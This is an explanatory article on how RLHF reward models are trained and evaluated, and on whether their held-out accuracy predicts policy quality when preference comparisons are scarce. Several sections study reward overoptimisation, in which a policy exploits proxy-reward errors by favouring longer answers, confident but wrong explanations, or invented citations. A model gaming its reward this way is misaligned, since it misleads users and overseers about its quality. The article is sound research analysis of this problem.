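# Reward-model accuracy, scarce preference data and the quality of fine-tuned language models

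## How a reward model is trained, tested and used to fine-tune a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which differs from answering a question well or refusing a harmful request. Nobody has a good way to write that behaviour down as a rule. It is much easier for a person to read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Each such judgement is called a comparison, and RLHF needs thousands of them.

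Developers first train a pretrained language model to imitate example responses. The result is called the initial policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of the initial policy's responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response by how much people would prefer it. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses with high scores.

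A reward model scores responses in place of people because a policy in training writes far more than people could read. The standard test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, on comparisons held out from its training. Researchers disagree about how well a good result on this test predicts the quality of the fine-tuned language model, and this question matters most when comparisons are scarce. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that large, high-quality sets of comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect.

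### From a comparison to a score

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a comparison between two responses to a request for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the person is interested in. The other says "Sure" and asks what kind of program the person is looking for. The annotator preferred the first. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the strength of the preference or the reason for it.

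A reward model often starts as a copy of the initial policy, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Suppose that partway through training it gives the first response 1.2 and the second 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a predicted preference:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

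The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is σ(0.8) = 0.69, or 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. In this example the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, it would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each update changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to the error, which is one minus the probability given to the annotator's choice. This pair therefore widens the gap with a weight of 0.31, and the opposite label would have narrowed it with a weight of 0.69. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

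The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Zhao points out that the loss directly indicates only whether a response should score above another response to the same prompt, not whether it is good.

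Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, read both responses and write a verdict, A or B, instead of producing a score. Some write out their reasoning first. Developers can check them against held-back comparisons in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies models of this kind.

### What accuracy measures, and why it stops short of 100%

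Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in training in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success, so guessing gives 50%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the preferred response must outscore several rejected responses to the same prompt. With three rejected responses, guessing gives 25%. They also write that a main reason for the measure's popularity is that it requires only labels that people can supply, not access to the true reward.

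Accuracy is a coarse measure. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one it ranks correctly by a margin of 5, and all mistakes count equally.

Accuracy also has a ceiling, which comes from the labels. If the 0.69 in the running-routine example is exactly right, 31 annotators in 100 would choose the second response, so a reward model with perfect scores would still disagree with 31% of the labels on pairs like this one. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, drew 300,000 labels at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities those scores implied, and found that 33.6% of the labels favored the response with the lower score. An exact copy of that reward model would get an accuracy of about 66% on labels like those.

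Human annotators disagree with each other at similar rates. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. The second figure implies a ceiling on reward-model accuracy. If two annotators from the same pool agree 72.6% of the time, a reward model that always gave the higher score to the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% if all the disagreement were on pairs that split annotators evenly, and 84% if disagreement were equally likely on every pair. An accuracy of 75% may therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another.

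The kind of disagreement also matters, and some of it is plain error. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, Anthropic's public set of chatbot comparisons, and averaged the score gaps. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap favoured the response that the human labeller had rejected. They then sorted the validation pairs by average gap and had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, label them again. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gap in the original label's favour, 54% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gap. The running routine, with an average gap of 0.0027, belongs to the middle group, so a reward model can learn hardly anything from it.

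But annotators may also disagree because they want different things or, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, because they had no settled preference until someone asked for one. In such cases no label is correct, so a reward model that disagrees with the label has not made a meaningful error. Some public datasets now collect several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of these datasets to train on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which preserves the disagreement. Most accuracy figures still use a single label per pair.

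### Accuracy on which comparisons?

Measured accuracy also depends on where the test comparisons come from. The cheapest option is to measure accuracy on the training source, by holding back part of the training set for testing. The prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the annotators are then all of the same kind as in training.

Public benchmarks test the reward model on data from other sources, and its accuracy can vary widely between test sets. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper that introduces one such benchmark, lists the results of several reward models on five test sets. The first model listed scores 83.7% on one set and 61.6% on another. Part of this gap reflects differences in how hard the sets are, so not all of it is a failure to generalise. An accuracy figure for a reward model is therefore incomplete without the test set it was measured on.

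On-policy accuracy is accuracy on comparisons between responses written by the policy being trained. At the start of training this is close to accuracy on the training source, because the initial policy wrote the training pairs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the two then diverge. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so training keeps its errors small on the kinds of response that the initial policy writes often and allows larger errors on others. As the policy changes, some of those other kinds become common, so the unchanged reward model is less accurate on the policy's responses than one fitted to the new mix would be.

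Ackermann and colleagues show that the mismatch can persist even with unlimited comparisons between the initial policy's responses if the reward model cannot represent the true preferences exactly. New comparisons between the current policy's responses would help, but people have to label them, and the policy changes again at the next update.

### Two ways to optimise a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. Developers draw n responses from the policy, score each one with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring response. This score is called the proxy reward because it substitutes for what people want.

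Selection still changes the distribution of responses that users see, and the usual measure of the change is the KL divergence from the initial policy. It is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. For best-of-n sampling it has a closed form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula depends only on how the proxy reward ranks responses. If a share u of the initial policy's possible responses score below a given response, keeping the best of n draws makes that response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the expression above, provided there are no ties. At n = 16 the divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a selected response has typically become about six times as likely. The divergence grows slowly with n, and Gao, Schulman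 and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

Policy-gradient training changes the weights. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored above expectation and lowers the probability of those below. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate that expectation:

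- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a further network to predict the expected score, and limits how far each update can move the policy.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also draws a group of responses per prompt, and measures each score against the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation.

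Developers often subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. Chen and colleagues and Zhao both give the formula for the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the initial policy was equally likely to write either of the two running responses, which score 1.2 and 0.4. With β = 1, the first becomes 2.2 times as likely as the second, and with β = 0.1, about 3,000 times as likely. A small β can therefore make the policy strongly favor one response over another because of a modest difference in score, even if that difference is a reward-model error.

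Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same formula so that developers can train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Online versions use a reward model to label new pairs of responses from the current policy during training.

KL divergence is a good measure of how much optimisation has taken place within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation. They also found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, though they warn that this could depend heavily on their settings.

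### Gold reward models

Someone has to judge the optimised policy's responses to find out whether it is any good, and has to do so at many points during optimisation to study how quality changes. Paying people to make so many judgements is hardly affordable. Aouad and colleagues, for example, evaluated their reward models on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, more than a million responses in total.

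Gao and colleagues introduced the usual way round the problem, which is to treat one large reward model as the ground truth. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model. Aouad and colleagues use the same design with current models, a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

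In such an experiment, researchers can measure the true reward of any response, so they can plot gold reward against proxy reward or KL divergence for a whole run. They can also vary the number of comparisons from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands while holding everything else fixed, which makes the method especially useful for studying scarce data.

The drawback of these experiments is that their ground truth is itself a model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that their method captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but misses any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as when an annotator picks a response that only appears to do what was asked. They add that reward models correlate with one another, so results may not carry over to human preferences. If a proxy makes the same errors as the gold model, an experiment could make optimisation look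 safer than it is. Their gold labels were also free of noise, unlike human labels.

A gold reward model may also be unreliable on the responses that matter most, those from an optimised policy. Like other reward models, it is tested on held-out data that can differ from those responses. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs to predict which of two human-written stories received more votes on Reddit, and it matched 79% of held-out labels. They note that this accuracy does not establish that its preferences are reliable on stories from such a policy.

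### Overoptimisation and policy regret

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible responses and a proxy that overrates two poor, initially rare ones. As optimisation against the proxy grows stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as the optimised distribution shifts further towards the overrated responses. An overoptimised policy can therefore be better than the initial policy but worse than the one that stopping earlier would have produced.

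Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimising the proxy reward instead of the gold reward, with the same method and the same amount of optimisation. It can be large without any overoptimisation. Suppose the gold rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same spread. The proxy then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-16 sampling raises the gold reward by an average of 1.77 when it selects responses by gold reward, but by 1.25 when it selects them by proxy reward, so the regret is 0.52. If less noise raises the proxy's accuracy to 86%, the regret falls to 0.18.

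In this idealised case, accuracy fully determines the amount of noise, and therefore the regret. The gold reward also never falls as n increases. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for independent, normally distributed noise. Because gold reward did fall in their experiments, they conclude that something else must have caused the decline. They mainly suspect errors on responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

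A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of pairs, but the policy is judged on responses it learned to produce by optimising the reward model's scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters in practice. Some hold that held-out accuracy is still a sound guide, and that a reward model that ranks unseen pairs better will usually train a better policy. Shang and colleagues, among others, argue that accuracy leaves out things training depends on, such as which errors the policy actually encounters and how widely scores vary across responses to one prompt (the reward variance). Aouad and colleagues formalise the idea that the number of comparisons limits how far a policy can usefully be optimised, since a small set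 may include little that resembles what the optimised policy will write (poor coverage).

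## The view that better held-out accuracy makes a better policy

Developers who choose reward models by held-out accuracy, and buy more comparisons to raise it, assume that more comparisons make a reward model more accurate and that a more accurate reward model makes a better policy. The first assumption holds up well as long as the new comparisons are of the same kind and quality as the old ones. The second has a short proof if the reward model is close to the truth on every response, but held-out accuracy can't establish that it is. The second may still be true of reward models trained in practice, and the experiment by Gao and colleagues tests this fairly directly.

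### How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Three projects from 2020 to 2022 measured how reward-model accuracy grows with the amount of human-labelled data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

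In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then asked people to compare pairs of answers. Their reward models gained about 1.8 points of accuracy each time the number of training comparisons doubled, up to a maximum of about 16,000. Doubling the number of parameters in the reward model added only about 0.4 points, although the trend with size was noisy.

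Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on comparisons of how helpful two chatbot responses were:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm in their formula. If it is the natural logarithm, using a tenth of the data lowers accuracy by 0.015 × 2.3, or about 3.5 points. If it is base 10, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Doubling the data would add 1.0 points with the natural logarithm and 0.45 with base 10. The natural logarithm is more likely, because it is the usual convention in machine learning and its gain per doubling is close to the figure for summaries.

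The table shows the three results on one scale, with the logarithm in the third taken as the natural logarithm. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the last column is 3.3 times the gain per doubling.

| Source | What people compared | Comparisons used | Gain per doubling | Cost of having a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
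| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with references | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness of chatbot responses | Up to about 90,000 | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |

These losses in accuracy are larger than they may look, because a reward model that is right 72% of the time is only 22 points better than guessing. Losing 3.5 points removes about a sixth of that advantage. A bigger reward model is also a poor substitute for the missing data. Under the formula, a reward model trained on a tenth of the comparisons needs about 140 times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy, whichever base the logarithm has.

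Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data, because disagreement among annotators limits it. Some datasets don't produce a straight line in the first place. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summary comparisons from 2020, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they found no simple rule for it. They also got more predictable curves from the helpfulness comparisons alone than from a mixture that included attempts to provoke harmful responses.

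### More data, or better labels?

Reward models now train on far larger datasets, and most of the labels come from language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources. They trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from an early version of 16 million pairs and tracked the average score on public benchmarks. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the initial one.

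The researchers then checked the labels and kept pairs whose recorded preference agreed with human annotators, or with language models prompted with similar human-labelled examples. The benchmark average now rose steadily as the data grew, and it rose most in the stage that added the most pairs. Reversing the labels of pairs that had failed the check, and adding those pairs back, raised it further. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the resulting mixture outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

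A smaller experiment in the same work shows that much depends on the annotators' working conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Comparisons from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. The average was 72.1 when annotators also had notes on the type of task and on what a good answer would need, and 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. The three groups labelled different but similar sets of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the last is too large to be explained that way.

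On the older curves, a gain of 3.2 points would take two or three doublings of the data. The comparison is loose, since a benchmark average measures something different from accuracy on the training source. But it suggests that a developer with money for a few thousand comparisons should consider spending some of it on better labels rather than more labels. Liu and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which more data improved the prediction of objective preferences, such as which answer is correct, but not of subjective ones.

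So the first claim needs a qualification about quality. With it, the claim is well supported, at least for accuracy on comparisons like those in training.

### A guarantee if the proxy is close everywhere

The second claim can be proved in one idealised case. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the proxy reward of every possible response is within e of its gold reward. Let J(π) be the average gold reward of a policy π on that prompt, and Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward. Then J(π) and Ĵ(π) differ by at most e for any policy, because the two rewards differ by at most e on each response.

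Now let π* be the policy with the highest average gold reward and π̂ the one with the highest average proxy reward. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − e ≥ Ĵ(π*) − e ≥ J(π*) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the rewards are close, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ on the proxy. Policy regret is therefore at most 2e.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose two responses have gold rewards of 1 and 0, and the proxy scores both at 0.5, an error of 0.5 on each. If the policy chooses the second, it loses 1 in gold reward, which is exactly 2e.

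The same argument covers the methods that developers use. In best-of-n sampling, the response with the highest proxy reward has a gold reward at most 2e below that of the best of the n responses drawn. A KL penalty subtracts the same amount from both objectives for any given policy, so the bound applies to gold reward minus the penalty. The premise can also be a little weaker. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so the proxy only has to be within e of the gold reward after the best constant shift.

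It also limits overoptimisation. If the average proxy reward never falls during training, the average gold reward can never drop more than 2e below any level it reached earlier. A developer who knew e would therefore know the largest possible drop, however hard they optimised. Halving e would halve that drop, and in this sense a better reward model guarantees a better result.

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

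Nobody knows e for a real reward model. It is the largest error over all possible responses, whereas held-out accuracy is an average over pairs from a particular source and depends only on which response in each pair scored higher.

If a reward model ranked every possible pair correctly, this wouldn't matter much. Best-of-n sampling would always pick the best response available, even if the scores were badly off. This becomes a problem once accuracy is below 100%, because the errors can be concentrated among the responses that optimisation favours.

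A reward model could rank ordinary responses perfectly but give its highest scores to one kind of bad response, which the initial policy writes once in every 1,000 attempts. A random pair from the initial policy would contain exactly one such response with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.2%, so accuracy on these pairs would be about 99.8%, far better than any real reward model achieves on human labels. Best-of-16 sampling would pick a bad response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 sampling 63% of the time. A policy trained until it wrote only these bad responses would have moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the initial policy. That isn't very far, since Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats with best-of-n sampling alone.

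Bai and colleagues found a real case of a large error on a single response. Their reward models scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another group reported that people averaged 75%. One comparison is between two answers to a question about how United States presidential elections work. The better answer is an admission of not knowing, and the worse one is a confident explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models rated the worse one much higher. Researchers had written it by hand, and Bai and colleagues suspect it was unlike the model-written text the reward models had trained on. A policy that learned to write similar answers would also get high scores.

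A low average error gives only a weak guarantee. Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the proxy's average error on selected responses is at most nē, where ē is its average error on the initial policy's responses. Repeating the proof with nē in place of e shows that regret is at most 2nē, which is 3.2 when n = 16 and ē = 0.1. In the earlier bell-curve example, perfect selection from 16 draws gained only 1.77, so this bound does not rule out losing the entire gain.

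Someone who trusts accuracy could fairly reply that examples like the one-in-1,000 response are contrived. Real reward models are not built by an adversary, and whatever improves them on held-out pairs may well improve them elsewhere. Bai and colleagues have some evidence that the scores themselves are informative. They sorted held-out pairs by the gap between the two scores, using reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, and found that people preferred the higher-scoring response about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicted from the gap. This property is called calibration. A reward model can be accurate without being calibrated, and calibration is closer than accuracy to what the proof requires.

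But they checked calibration on the same kind of responses as in training, and report that robustness fails badly once optimisation pushes scores much higher. Accuracy was also lower on pairs in which both responses scored well. They give three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to be close in quality. Only the first two are faults in the reward model. All three make the reward model less useful as the policy improves, so its accuracy on ordinary pairs will tend to overstate how well it can guide later training.

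### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues could test the reply directly, because they could score any response with their gold reward model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller ones that were barely better than chance. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written examples. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to 0 and scaled gold rewards to a standard deviation of 1.

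They then plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning with PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In each formula, α sets how fast gold reward rises and β sets how strongly that rise slows and then reverses, and both depend on the proxy. The second formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

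For best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws per prompt. By d = 5 the whole gain is gone. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would double to 2.5 and move out to d = 5, or 25 nats. Reaching that point would take some 200 billion draws per prompt, so in practice nobody using best-of-n sampling would see the decline.

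For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The peak's location is very sensitive to β because β appears in the exponent.

The best-of-n formula passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, but before running the experiment with 60,000 draws, and it predicted the new results well.

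One of their prompts, which asked what is full of holes but still holds water, shows what the decline can look like with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Among ten draws, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100 draws, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold reward was −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, the proxy's top choice was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

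When they varied the proxy's size and kept the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so they differed only in β. Larger proxies led to higher peaks. They attribute most of β to errors on responses unlike those in the training comparisons, and interpret the improvement as greater robustness. If they are right, this is the kind of improvement the reply depends on, because it occurs on responses outside the data that anyone would use to measure accuracy.

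Two further results suggest that the reward model matters most. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further than best-of-n sampling does, yet the two methods look similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the rewards and reached a higher peak in gold reward.

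Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall in human ratings of summaries when they optimised policies to different degrees against one reward model. The reward model's held-out accuracy was the same throughout, so it could at best predict how good the policy would be at a given amount of optimisation, or at its peak.

The method of optimisation matters in practice too. Nakano and colleagues used reward models trained on about 16,000 comparisons. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred it to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the reward model, people preferred the new model's answers to the original's only 58% of the time. Part of the gap may be because drawing 64 answers uses much more computation, and because reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. But they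 also suggest that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from policies that had been trained on demonstrations or improved by selection, so it may have been harder to exploit through selection than through reinforcement learning.

### What happens when comparisons are few

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. They did this for a 12-million-parameter proxy with reinforcement learning, and for every combination of proxy size and data size with best-of-n sampling. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the trends in α and β were less clean than those for proxy size.

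They found a threshold at roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer than that, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to that of guessing, and optimising against them improved the policy very little. Above about 2,000, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving. They note that some of their other, internal findings contradict this last result, so it may be specific to the set-up.

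A small dataset means fewer training steps as well as fewer comparisons, and either could be the problem. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared proxies trained for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons with proxies trained for a single pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that gives each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

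| Training data | Validation loss | Highest accuracy possible if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the loss, not measured. For a calibrated reward model with a given loss, accuracy is highest when the model is equally confident about every pair. The extra passes hardly changed the loss and did not improve the gold reward, while four times as many comparisons clearly improved both. A developer with 2,000 comparisons therefore can't make up for the shortage by training on them for longer.

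The threshold also shows that extrapolating a learning curve to smaller datasets is risky. With the natural logarithm, Bai and colleagues' formula predicts an accuracy of about 65% for a very large reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, but every proxy in the other experiment was close to chance with that many. One likely reason is that Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the models had already learned something about which text people prefer. The figure of 2,000 is therefore probably specific to small GPT-3 models from 2022 that learned preferences from a single dataset, and a current model might need fewer.

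The two claims agree in this experiment. The policy improved when there were enough comparisons to lower the validation loss, but not when there were too few.

### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues went further and hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss should be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that were true, scarce preference data would harm the policy only by raising the loss. A developer with few comparisons could train a larger reward model to the same loss as someone with more data and a smaller model, and expect an equally good policy.

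They tested it by plotting each proxy's validation loss against the gold reward of the best of 1,000 draws, and described the result as "some weak evidence" in favour. It is weak partly because the test covers only one amount of optimisation, about 6 nats, and two proxies with equal gold rewards there could differ with more optimisation. The proxies also belonged to the same family of models and learned from the same gold model's labels on the same policy's responses, differing only in size and the number of comparisons. Two reward models that learned from different annotators or different kinds of prompt could have equal losses but make quite different mistakes, and the experiment could not have shown this.

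The hypothesis is also about loss, which rises steeply when a proxy is wrong by a wide margin. Accuracy doesn't depend on the margin, so proxies with equal accuracy might not be equally robust, even if proxies with equal loss were.

Bai and colleagues found similar evidence using only human labels. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each, and optimised policies against one while scoring the responses with the other. The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used for training gave the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and in their formula larger ones are also more accurate. This agrees with the view, but the two halves came from the same annotators and the same models, so the test would have missed any mistake that both reward models had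 learned.

The remaining difficulty is that held-out pairs grow less relevant as the policy changes. Both groups favour the same remedy, which is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, and their crowdworkers judged the resulting models to be significantly better. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total gold reward is

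R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so splitting the work into k rounds adds βd log k. New rounds help with the decline that β describes, and leave the losses from ordinary noise, which are part of α, as they were.

With scarce data, though, α and β would not stay the same. Dividing 10,000 comparisons among five rounds leaves 2,000 per round, which is the threshold below which the 2022 proxies learned almost nothing. A reward model trained only on its own round's comparisons would be right at that threshold. Pooling comparisons from earlier rounds would help later reward models, but the first would still have only 2,000 to learn from.

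## The view that scarce comparisons limit how far a policy can be optimised

A set of 2,000 comparisons covers at most 4,000 responses. A policy can write far more, and optimisation pushes it towards responses it seldom wrote when developers collected the comparisons. The argument for a limit is that a few comparisons determine the reward only for the compared responses and very similar ones. They therefore limit how much a policy's quality can improve and how far it should move from the initial policy to do so. Held-out accuracy is a poor indicator of this limit because the responses in the test pairs resemble those in the training pairs.

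A developer with one batch of comparisons is in the same position as a learner in offline reinforcement learning, who has to work from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues' list of the basic difficulties in this setting includes limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the policy being learned.

### How one rare comparison can mislead a policy

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy can fail if the comparison that matters is rare, no matter how many comparisons there are in total. Its example has four responses to one prompt, and the reward depends on two features. Suppose the first feature is an invented citation, which lowers the reward by 1 point, and the second is a clear layout, which raises it by 0.1.

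| Response | Invented citation | Clear layout | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

D is the best response. All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, which both contain an invented citation, so these comparisons give information only about layout. Only the remaining comparison, between B and C, gives evidence about citations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator prefers B, the worse of the two, with probability σ(−1), or 27%.

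When that happens, ordinary reward-model training (maximum likelihood) gives invented citations a positive score. A then outranks D regardless of the score for layout, and the policy picks A or B and loses at least 1 point. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and it doesn't shrink as n grows, because every extra comparison is between A and B. Zhu and colleagues prove a more conservative lower bound of 0.1 for any n above 1.

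Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 comparisons, about one test pair in 10,000 would involve C, so a reward model with the right sign for citations and one with the wrong sign would differ in accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic policy avoids this failure. It judges each response by the lowest reward that is reasonably consistent with the data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward r̂:

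pessimistic score of y = r̂(y) − c √(x(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x(y))

Here x(y) lists the features of response y relative to some reference response, and Σ measures how much the compared pairs differed in each feature. The factor c depends on the confidence required and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With C as the reference, the square root is about 1 for D but about √n for A and B, since only one comparison tested the citation feature. The penalty on D therefore vanishes as n grows, while the penalty on A and B stays the same. If the true reward is among those consistent with the data, the pessimistic score of A is at most −0.9, so the policy never chooses A over C. With few comparisons it may choose C instead of D, which lowers the reward by only 0.1.

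In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore roughly halves the bound. The data need to cover only the best policy, or another good policy that the developer would be content to match. Maximum likelihood lacks this guarantee, because a response that the comparisons cover poorly can receive the highest score. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

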